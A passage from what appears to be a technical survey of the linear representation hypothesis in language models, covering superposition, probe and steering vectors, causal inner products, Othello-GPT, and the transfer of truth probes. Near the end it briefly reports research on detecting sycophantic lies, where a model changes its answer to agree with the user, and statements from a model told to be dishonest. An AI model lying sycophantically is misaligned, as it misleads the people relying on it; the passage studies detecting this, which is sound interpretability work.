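The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises when their vectors overlap. In a linear network, the overlap always raises the right-hand sum by at least as much as an extra feature lowers the left-hand sum. With a ReLU, negative overlaps add no error as long as only one feature is active, which is why sparse data makes superposition more likely.

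The network may drop some features even when all are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) assumes equal importance and distinguishes a partial regime, where the network represents more features than it has dimensions but drops some, from one where it represents them all.

These experiments show that training can produce superposition when superposition reduces the loss. They are not evidence that features are directions, because the equation $h = Wx$ represents each feature as a direction by assumption. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

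### Interference in 4,096 dimensions

The pentagon's vectors overlap heavily because two dimensions leave them little room. With thousands of dimensions, even vectors chosen at random are nearly perpendicular.

Setting each of $d$ coordinates to $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ at random gives a unit vector. The dot product of two such vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, because both have length one. It is a sum of $d$ terms, each equal to $1/d$ or $-1/d$. Most of the terms cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d} \times 1/d = 1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 4{,}096$, a common width for models with around seven billion parameters, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

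Now suppose that a model of this width represents a million features with random unit vectors, and that 50 of them are active, each with a value of 1. Reading some other feature along its own vector picks up 50 errors of about 1/64. If their signs are random, together they come to about

$$\frac{\sqrt{50}}{64} \approx 0.11$$

Active features therefore read as roughly 1 and inactive ones as roughly 0, give or take 0.11. A cutoff of 0.5 would almost never miss an active feature and would misclassify about three of the million inactive ones as active.

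The error would be much larger if a text activated exactly the 50 features whose vectors overlap most with the one being read. In a random set of a million vectors, those 50 cosines average about 0.064, so the total error is about 3.2, more than three times the reading of a feature that is present. This is extremely unlikely if active features are a random selection, but real texts activate related features together. A recipe, for example, activates many features to do with food. If features that occur together also have similar vectors, the estimate of 0.11 is too low.

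### How many dimensions linear decoding needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, worked out what it takes to rule out the worst case. They split the hypothesis into separate claims about how a model stores features and how it can read them. Linear representation is the familiar weighted sum of representation vectors, with $z_i$ for the value of feature $i$:

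$$h = \sum_{i=1}^m z_i\, r_i$$

Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector $w_i$ whose dot product with the activation is close to the feature's value:

$$\lvert w_i \cdot h - z_i \rvert < \varepsilon$$

Substituting the sum for $h$ shows what the probe has to do:

$$w_i \cdot h = \sum_{j=1}^m z_j\,(w_i \cdot r_j)$$

The product $w_i \cdot r_i$ should be close to 1, and $w_i \cdot r_j$ should be close to 0 for every other feature $j$. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions $m$ features need if the error must stay below $\varepsilon$ for every combination of at most $k$ active features with values between $-1$ and 1.

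If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough to recover every feature value exactly. This result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics concerned with recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements. A nonlinear decoder recovers the values by picking, from all the lists of feature values that would produce $h$, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

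For linear probes, Garg and colleagues proved that the smallest sufficient number of dimensions, $d_{\min}$, satisfies

$$c_\varepsilon\, \frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{m}{k} \;\le\; d_{\min} \;\le\; C_\varepsilon\, k^2 \log m$$

where $c_\varepsilon$ and $C_\varepsilon$ depend only on the tolerated error. (The lower bound also assumes that $\varepsilon$ isn't extremely small.) The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so a model can store exponentially many of them relative to its dimensions, with or without linear decoding. The number of active features matters more. Doubling it roughly doubles the dimensions needed with the best decoder and roughly quadruples them with linear probes. For a million features with 50 active, and with all constants left out, the compressed-sensing expression comes to about 500, and the bounds for linear probes to about 6,300 and 35,000.

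The upper bound comes from using the random vectors above both to represent features and to read them. If no two vectors overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features together cause an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Overlaps shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so making them $k$ times smaller takes $k^2$ times as many dimensions. The factor $\log m$ appears because a larger set of vectors has more pairs that might overlap too much by chance.

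For a million features, 50 of them active, the formula in the proof requires about 640,000 dimensions to guarantee an error below 0.5 with 99% probability. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is already only 0.11. The bounds are therefore a poor guide to how many features a real model can store if occasional mistakes are acceptable, as they presumably are in language models.

The lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover every possible choice of vectors. The products $w_i \cdot r_j$ form a table with $m$ rows and $m$ columns. Because the vectors have $d$ coordinates, the table has rank at most $d$, meaning that all its rows can be built by adding multiples of some $d$ of them. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1. Alon proved in 2003 that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If $d$ is too low, some entry off the diagonal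 must therefore be larger than $\varepsilon/k$.

One such entry does no harm by itself. The guarantee fails only if a single probe picks up errors from $k$ features that all push its reading the same way. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's theorem to every large enough subset of the features, and find that each subset contains an interfering pair. These pairs can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each feature and a line for each interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives a minimum number of lines for such a graph, and that minimum is large enough that some probe must pick up errors from at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of these errors have the same sign, or can be given the same sign by choosing the features' values, so a text that activates those $k$ features pushes the reading off by more than $\varepsilon$.

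The same lower bound holds if features are either present or absent and the probe has an offset and a ReLU. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't help if a text without the feature already gives a higher reading than a text with it. The ReLU did make superposition worthwhile in the toy model, but there it helped by removing small errors that the training loss would have penalised.

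A model can also store more features than its next layer can read separately. Each MLP neuron takes in one dot product, so a layer with a few thousand neurons can't have a separate neuron for each of exponentially many features.

### Two vectors for one feature

As the French example showed, a feature's probe vector and representation vector may point in different directions. This also affects ablation. Let a model with two dimensions represent "mentions a cat" and "has a cheerful tone" as follows:

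| | cat | cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| representation vector | $r_1 = (1, 0)$ | $r_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ |
| probe vector | $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$ | $w_2 = (0, 1.25)$ |

For a text with a cat value of 2 and a cheerful value of 1, the activation is

$$h = 2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$$

The probe vectors recover both values:

$$w_1 \cdot h = 2.6 - 0.6 = 2, \qquad w_2 \cdot h = 1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$$

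As before, this works because each probe vector is perpendicular to the *other* feature's representation vector. The dot product with $r_1$ gives 2.6 instead of 2.

Projecting out $r_1$ turns $h$ into $(0, 0.8)$. The cheerful reading is still 1, but the cat reading is now

$$w_1 \cdot (0, 0.8) = -0.6$$

instead of 0. Ablation removed 2.6 units of $r_1$ when the text had only 2. Subtracting $2r_1$ leaves $(0.6, 0.8)$, which reads as 0 for cat and 1 for cheerful. Projecting out the probe vector $w_1$ instead does bring the cat reading to 0, but it raises the cheerful reading from 1 to 2.2. Removing one feature without disturbing the other takes both vectors, with $w_1$ to measure how much is there and $r_1$ to subtract it.

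Much larger mismatches are possible. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$, $r^*$ and $w^*$, and set

$$r_i = c_i + \lambda r^*, \qquad w_i = c_i + \lambda w^*$$

With $\lambda = 3$, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature's own probe and representation vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1. Linear decoding still works if the number of dimensions is increased by a constant factor, because the shared parts $r^*$ and $w^*$ are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the $c_i$. This arrangement requires long vectors, because if all vectors have length one and the readings are accurate, each feature's probe vector must be nearly the same as its representation vector, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

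The extreme version, which nobody claims language models contain, shows that two features can have similar representation vectors and still be easy to tell apart. It also shows that a probe vector and a steering vector can belong to the same feature even when the cosine between them is low.

### Why cosines depend on an inner product

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain the difference between the two kinds of vector by how they change when the coordinates change. If we measure length in centimetres instead of metres, a displacement of 2 becomes 200, and a weight that multiplies it must be divided by 100 to give the same result.

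In general, suppose an invertible matrix $A$ replaces every activation $h$ with $Ah$. Representation vectors are displacements of the activation, so $r$ becomes $Ar$. Probe vectors have to become $A^{-\top}w$, using the inverse of the transpose, because this keeps every reading the same:

$$(A^{-\top}w) \cdot (Ar) = w \cdot r$$

In the cat example, take the matrix whose rows are the two probe vectors:

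$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The activation $(2.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(2, 1)$, which lists the feature values. Both cat vectors become $(1, 0)$ and both cheerful vectors become $(0, 1)$. The cosine between the two representation vectors falls from 0.6 to 0, and the cosine between the cat feature's representation and probe vectors rises from 0.8 to 1, but the readings stay the same.

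A cosine requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines which vectors count as perpendicular. The ordinary dot product is one such rule. Yao and colleagues prove that if every invertible change of coordinates counts as harmless, no consistent rule turns probe vectors into representation vectors, except the one that turns them all into zero. Because programs store both kinds of vector as lists of $d$ numbers, it is easy to compare them by cosine, or to steer with a probe vector, without noticing that doing so assumes a particular inner product.

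This objection is much stronger inside an attention head with ordinary dot-product attention than in the residual stream. In the residual stream, normalisation rules out a general $A$ but allows rotations, which preserve cosines. Ordinary cosines between two residual-stream vectors are therefore well defined, though they may not be a good measure of how concepts relate. In the attention head, doubling one coordinate of every query and halving the same coordinate of every key leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the cosine between two keys.

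### An inner product chosen by meaning

The best-known attempt to choose an inner product deliberately is Park, Choe and Veitch's *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*. It starts with counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen". As Lee and colleagues summarise it, a concept can be linear in three ways. The differences between the words in each pair may lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe may measure the concept, or adding a vector may change it.

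The unembedding connects these notions. Write $h$ for the normalised final activation and $c_v$ for the unembedding vector of token $v$. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities, so

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = (c_{\text{queen}} - c_{\text{king}}) \cdot h$$

The difference between the unembedding vectors of "queen" and "king" is a probe vector for gender. If "woman" minus "man" is parallel to it, the same direction measures gender for both pairs. Changing the output from "king" to "queen" without changing anything else requires adding a representation vector to $h$, and this vector may point in a different direction from the probe vector.

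The model's predictions don't determine which inner product relates the two. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why. Replacing every unembedding vector $c_v$ with $A(c_v - c_0)$, for any fixed vector $c_0$, and every $h$ with $A^{-\top}h$ lowers each token's score by the same amount, $c_0 \cdot h$, which softmax ignores. The probabilities are therefore the same for every invertible $A$, but the angles between unembedding vectors depend on $A$.

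Park and colleagues choose the inner product based on what the concepts mean. Two concepts are causally separable if changing one does not affect the distribution of the other, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) restates the definition. Gender and language are plausibly separable, since one can change "king" to "queen" without changing the language, or to the French "roi" without changing the gender. The causal inner product makes separable concepts perpendicular. In the cat example, it would be the ordinary dot product after applying $A$. In the old coordinates, multiplying $r_1$ and $r_2$ by $A^\top A$ then gives exactly $w_1$ and $w_2$, respectively. A suitable inner product thus unifies measurement and intervention by converting each feature's representation vector into its probe vector.

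Park and colleagues found directions in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 for concepts including gender, translation from English to French, and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. Directions for separable concepts were close to perpendicular under the inner product the researchers used.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks because random vectors pass the same test, as Golechha and co-authors pointed out in 2024. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.016. In practice, estimating the causal inner product also relies on whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction. Golechha and co-authors showed that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even if no concepts are causally separable.

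Later work by Park and co-authors on hierarchies met a similar objection. They predicted that the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to "animal", and found a cosine close to zero. Replacing "animal" with a random vector gives a very different result, but Lee and colleagues note that this contrast is largely trivial. If $v$ and $q$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $v - q$ and $q$ is always $-0.71$, whatever they represent.

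*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same procedure for finding concept vectors to embeddings built only from how often words occur together, and again gets approximately perpendicular vectors. The geometry may be real in this case, but it doesn't require any mechanism specific to language models or to hierarchies.

Parallel vectors are much harder to get by chance than perpendicular ones. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 between "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" would be about 19 standard deviations from the average for random vectors. The best evidence in this line of work is therefore that the difference vectors for one concept point in similar directions, not that different concepts are perpendicular. Yao and colleagues view the causal inner product more favourably. They argue that Park and colleagues, by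 stating it openly, turned a vague disagreement into a precise question about which inner product supports the claim.

### Why training might produce directions

None of this explains why the differences should be parallel. Elhage and colleagues gave some informal reasons. A neuron that compares its input with a template gives a larger output when the match is better. A neuron in the next layer can read a direction in one step, while nonlinear representations may take several layers to read. A network with linear representations may also generalise better to combinations it has not seen. These reasons make directions plausible, but they don't show that training produces them.

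*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives directions from the training objective in a simplified model of language. In this model, every concept is either on or off. Each token corresponds to one setting of all the concepts, and each context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open. The network learns a vector $h$ for each context and a vector $c_v$ for each token $v$, and predicts the next token by applying softmax to their dot products.

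Consider the contexts that leave gender open. If the network has learned the same odds of female to male for every pair of words in all these contexts, then

$$(c_{\text{queen}} - c_{\text{king}}) \cdot h = (c_{\text{woman}} - c_{\text{man}}) \cdot h$$

for each such $h$. The two differences can then disagree only in directions perpendicular to all these activations. Within the subspace that the activations span, they are identical. The assumption about the odds holds if concepts are statistically independent, but they rarely are in real text, where "king" against "queen" and "man" against "woman" have different odds.

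Jiang and colleagues therefore gave a separate argument for contexts that settle the concept. Let $h_1$ be the activation for a context that implies "female", $h_0$ the activation for one that implies "male", and $v$ the difference $c_{\text{queen}} - c_{\text{king}}$. After the female context, "king" should have no probability relative to "queen", and after the male context it should be the other way round. Training on these contexts amounts to minimising

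$$e^{-v \cdot h_1} + e^{\,v \cdot h_0}$$

No finite $v$ brings this to zero, so gradient descent keeps making $v$ longer. An earlier result in optimisation theory shows that the direction of $v$ still converges to the one that separates $h_1$ from $h_0$ by the widest margin. For example, if $h_1 = (1, 1)$ and $h_0 = (1, -1)$, $v$ turns towards $(0, 1)$ whether it starts at $(3, 0)$ or at $(-2, 1)$. The difference between "woman" and "man" is trained with the same $h_1$ and $h_0$, so it also turns towards $(0, 1)$. In the limit, all the differences for one concept become parallel.

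This explanation is attractive because it doesn't depend on the architecture or require concepts to be independent. In simulations, Jiang and colleagues found linear structure even when they generated the dependencies between concepts at random, and they confirmed some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2. But the theorem covers only a small part of training. It applies to only two contexts, with the context vectors held fixed while the token vectors change. It also assumes plain gradient descent rather than Adam, whose steps depend on the choice of axes.

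A larger limitation of both theories is that, as Lee and colleagues stress, their proofs apply only to the last layer. Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues define a model by its final activation and its unembedding, and the log-odds of two tokens are exactly a dot product with that activation. The same argument doesn't work for an activation from an earlier layer, which still has to pass through attention, normalisation and MLPs. Yet linear decoding and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, for reasons that remain unknown.

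### Co-occurrence frequency in the training data

A theory of why concepts become directions should also explain why some don't. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied this question for factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found that a linear map could approximate how a model got from the subject of a fact to its object, but only for some relations. The map worked for more than 80% of pairs of countries and their largest cities, but for less than 30% of pairs of stars and their constellations.

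For "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be the activation at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and $o$ the activation at the last token in the final layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The approximation is

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

The researchers estimated the matrix $W$ by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect $o$, averaging over eight examples of the relation, and rescaling the result. To test the map, they used it to edit $s$ so that the model would predict the object of another example, such as "guitar". The relation's causality score is the share of these edits that succeeded.

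Merullo and colleagues fitted such maps for 25 relations in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They could reconstruct the training batches for the OLMo models, so they searched about 2 trillion tokens for more than 10,000 names and counted how often each subject and object occurred in the same sequence. They repeated the measurements at eight points during training.

The causality score correlated with the average number of co-occurrences at $r = 0.82$, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Average scores rose above 0.9 once the subjects and objects of a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The point in training at which a relation reached these counts made little difference. Some relations below the threshold also had good linear maps, so high frequency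 isn't strictly required.

One possible explanation is that models learn frequent facts better, and how accurately the models recalled a relation did correlate with how good its linear map was. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hernandez and colleagues had found relations that a model had learned well without a good linear map, such as the relation between companies and their CEOs.

The result also concerns a different kind of linearity from the rest of the theory. $W$ is a matrix that connects two layers and usually two token positions, whereas a feature's representation vector belongs to a single location. A relation can have an accurate linear map even if no single direction represents the relation.

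Still, the threshold might fit the theory of Jiang and colleagues. In that theory, differences become parallel only in the limit of endless training, and gradient descent approaches that limit slowly. Pairs of words that rarely occur together receive few useful updates, so their differences may not have lined up by the time training ends. Neither study tested this. The evidence is also only correlational and comes from three models, so it doesn't establish whether frequency itself causes the linear maps to form. Training otherwise identical models on text in which some facts appear more or less often would test this directly.

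## Evidence from probes: reading a feature off a layer

The theories of why concepts become directions apply mainly to the last layer. To test whether a feature is a direction at an earlier layer, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts the feature from activations. Training a linear probe means searching for a matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that satisfy the definition by Lee and colleagues.

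### Fitting a probe

Suppose we want a probe for French after layer 10. We collect texts labeled "French" or "not French", run each one through the model, and save the activation at the same position in each, such as the last token. The model's weights stay fixed. We then fit a linear rule to some of the activations and test it on the rest.

The separate test is essential because the probe has one weight for every coordinate. With 4,096 coordinates and only 1,000 texts, a linear rule can generally fit any labels perfectly, including random ones.

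Many studies report the test result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a probe that detects French, this is the probability that a randomly chosen French text gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen text in another language. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that ranks every pair wrong.

The simplest probe vector is the difference in means, the average French activation minus the average of the others:

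$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Logistic regression instead gives each text a probability of being French:

$$P(\text{French}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Logistic regression adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on the length of $w$. Texts whose correct labels are already highly probable hardly affect the fit, so $w$ depends mostly on the difficult ones.

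If the feature is a number, such as a year, ridge regression minimises the squared error plus $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. Let the rows of $A$ be the activations and $y$ the list of values, both with their averages subtracted. Then

$$w = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top y$$

The formula also works for French if we label the texts 1 and $-1$. With equal numbers of each, $A^\top y$ is a multiple of the difference in means. The inverse matrix then corrects for the other ways the activations vary. If $\lambda$ is very large, this correction disappears and ridge regression gives the direction of the difference in means.

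The correction can change the direction a lot. In the toy model, French has the representation vector $r = (3, 4)$ and formality has $s = (1, 0)$. If formality ranges evenly from 0 to 10 in both languages, it cancels out of the difference in means, which is then exactly the representation vector $r$. But reading along $r$ gives 30 for the most formal English text and only 25 for the least formal French one, so no threshold separates the languages. Regression with a small $\lambda$ finds the direction of the earlier probe vector $(0, 0.25)$, which separates them without mistakes.

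Suppose the French training texts are also four units more formal on average. The difference in means becomes $r + 4s = (7, 4)$, which partly measures formality. Regression still gets the right answer, but only because the toy activations contain no noise. With real activations, any of these methods can pick up a property that tends to occur with the intended one.

### Othello-GPT: black and white, or mine and yours

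In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, received each game only as a list of moves and was not given the board or the rules, but its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that opened with C5 still had an error rate of 0.02%.

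Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT represented the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did little better on the trained model than on one with random weights. Nonlinear probes (small MLPs) did far better, so the researchers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained model but changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was.

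| Study | Probe | Labels | Accuracy, lowest and highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | linear, untrained model | black, white, empty | 71.1–73.3% |
| Li and colleagues | linear | black, white, empty | 76.9–79.6% |
| Li and colleagues | nonlinear | black, white, empty | 88.7–98.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | linear | black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

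Nanda and colleagues number their layers from $x^0$ to $x^7$. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% accuracy at $x^4$ and peaked at $x^6$.

The labels matter this much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 on odd-numbered moves and $-1$ on even-numbered ones. The disc is black when $m \times t = 1$. If the activation contains $m$ along one direction and $t$ along another, no linear rule can compute their product, but a small MLP can. The nonlinear probe may therefore have computed the colours itself from two features that the model represents linearly.

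This would also explain why the linear probes for colour were not more accurate. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 75% of the time.

On odd-numbered moves, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a linear probe for black should work on those moves alone, and on even-numbered moves with the opposite sign. The direction for "this disc is black" therefore reverses from one token position to the next, and a probe trained on all positions together finds neither direction.

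The result has held up in other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

A direction could represent a quantity as well as a category. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this with places and dates in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran nearly 190,000 names and headlines through the Llama-2 models, saved the activation at the last token of each, and fitted ridge regressions. The probe for places had two vectors, one for latitude and one for longitude. The other probes predicted the year a historical figure died, the release date of a song, film or book, or the publication date of a headline. They put all songs by the same artist in either the training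 set or the test set, so that the probe couldn't score well by identifying the artist.

They scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. To check for nonlinear structure, they also trained MLP probes with 256 neurons. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, at 60% of its depth:

| Dataset | Entries | Linear $R^2$ | MLP $R^2$ |
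|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Across the three model sizes, the MLP probe never improved $R^2$ by more than 0.02 over the linear probe, and it sometimes did worse. A linear readout therefore captures nearly everything this kind of nonlinear probe can find.

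Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a latitude probe could also get a high $R^2$ if the model had no map at all, only a separate direction for each country. The probe could add up the country directions, each multiplied by that country's average latitude. It would then put every place at the centre of its country, but the geography would come from the probe's training labels.

They tested this by leaving whole countries out of the training set. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the error on a country's places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe was trained without that country. The probe tended to put unseen countries in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. For historical figures, leaving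 out whole centuries hardly changed the error (0.115 against 0.119).

These results rule out the simplest version of the country explanation, though the researchers note that a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders could still produce them. The model's own weights provide better evidence that the direction isn't an artifact of the probe. Some individual MLP neurons, which nobody trained on coordinates, have weights that point in a similar direction to the probe vector, and reading activations along those weights also predicts location or date.

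### Random labels and untrained models

A high score may reflect what the probe learned from its labels more than what the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with random labels. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for parts of speech. For the control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word.

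A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones. An MLP probe correctly predicted 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the MLP, so the MLP's success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity (26.0 points versus 31.4).

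*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised the control for always giving a word the same tag, which makes memorising the best strategy. In real text, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control on a model with random weights, accuracy fell substantially, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Selectivity is still a useful warning sign, but it reflects more than a probe's capacity to memorise.

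The choice of what to randomise depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Because success rates differ between positions, such a probe could be detecting only the position. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by 0.284 AUROC on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B and by 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

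Another control is an untrained model, which shows how much a probe can recover from the input tokens and the architecture alone. In Othello-GPT, that accounted for most of the linear probe's score for colours. Li and colleagues found 71 to 73% accuracy for an untrained model, whereas Nanda and colleagues report only 34 to 37%. The higher figure is the more demanding comparison, because the lower one is worse than calling every square empty, which would be right about half the time.

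### Correlated properties and new datasets

None of these controls detects a probe that has learned the wrong property. Detecting one requires test data that separates the intended property from whatever it usually occurs with.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on statements with "not", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0.

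A score of 0 means the probe separated the statements perfectly but labelled them the wrong way round. A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would do this, because a matching pair makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. Testing only on plain statements could not have revealed the mistake. Probes from the middle layers did transfer to the negated statements.

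Most recent tests of transfer concern truth or correctness, and their results differ on how well a single direction works across datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven sets of questions on general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between the general-knowledge sets but mostly failed elsewhere. A probe trained on six of the sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The cosine between two probe vectors was usually below 0.5 and correlated with how well the probes transferred ($r = 0.59$).

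"Orthogonal" is too strong for that last result. These activations have 3,584 coordinates, so unrelated vectors would typically have a cosine of about 0.017, and a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would indicate substantial similarity. The failures to transfer are better evidence for separate directions than the cosines are.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five types of truth: by definition, in fact, by logic, in fiction and in ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, and AUROCs were above 0.95 when the training and test data were of the same type. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on statements from a model instructed to be dishonest scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below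 chance.

One probe trained on all the data did well everywhere. Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind of data failed to find it. But as with the latitude probe, a joint probe could be adding up separate directions, one for each kind of lie. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this. Their probe trained on all seven sets did about as well as the plain sum of the seven separate probe vectors. Transfer to a type of statement the probe has never seen is more convincing, and the five types of truth passed that test.

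Ying and colleagues could also predict transfer much better by replacing the ordinary cosine with one that takes the data into account. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the test activations, they compute

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This formula predicted AUROC on new data with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, which helps explain its success. Two probes whose readings rise and fall together will classify texts similarly, even if their vectors differ in directions along which the activations barely vary.

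Other studies also find that transfer depends on how similar the datasets are. Correctness probes in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) transferred between two sets of mathematics problems but not reliably from logic to mathematics. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on each of 29 datasets after training them on the other 28. The best kind of probe averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on the new datasets, down from 0.998 in distribution. An MLP probe averaged 0.844 within each new dataset but 0.747 across the pooled datasets, because it could still rank texts within a dataset but no single cutoff worked for every dataset.

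### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a vector, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still predicted tense from the vectors of an encoder trained on this data with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same type of encoder trained on mixed tenses.

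Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing, but it was still the same with and without varied tenses. In another experiment, the task was to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance.

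These encoders were small and much older than current language models, and the probes were MLPs. Almost any property of a text is also of some use in predicting the next word, so it is harder to find one that is irrelevant to the whole task. But the later layers may still not use a property at the location where it is probed, as in the toy model whose output depended only on a direction perpendicular to French.

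A successful probe also doesn't show that its vector is the only one that works. Ying and colleagues trained a truth probe on all their data, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this, and the first five directions they found were perpendicular to one another and each classified truth well across domains. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has five truth features. In the toy model, removing the direction of the probe vector $(0, 0.25)$ leaves the first coordinate, where French texts still average 3 units more than English ones, so a second probe would succeed even though French has only one representation vector.

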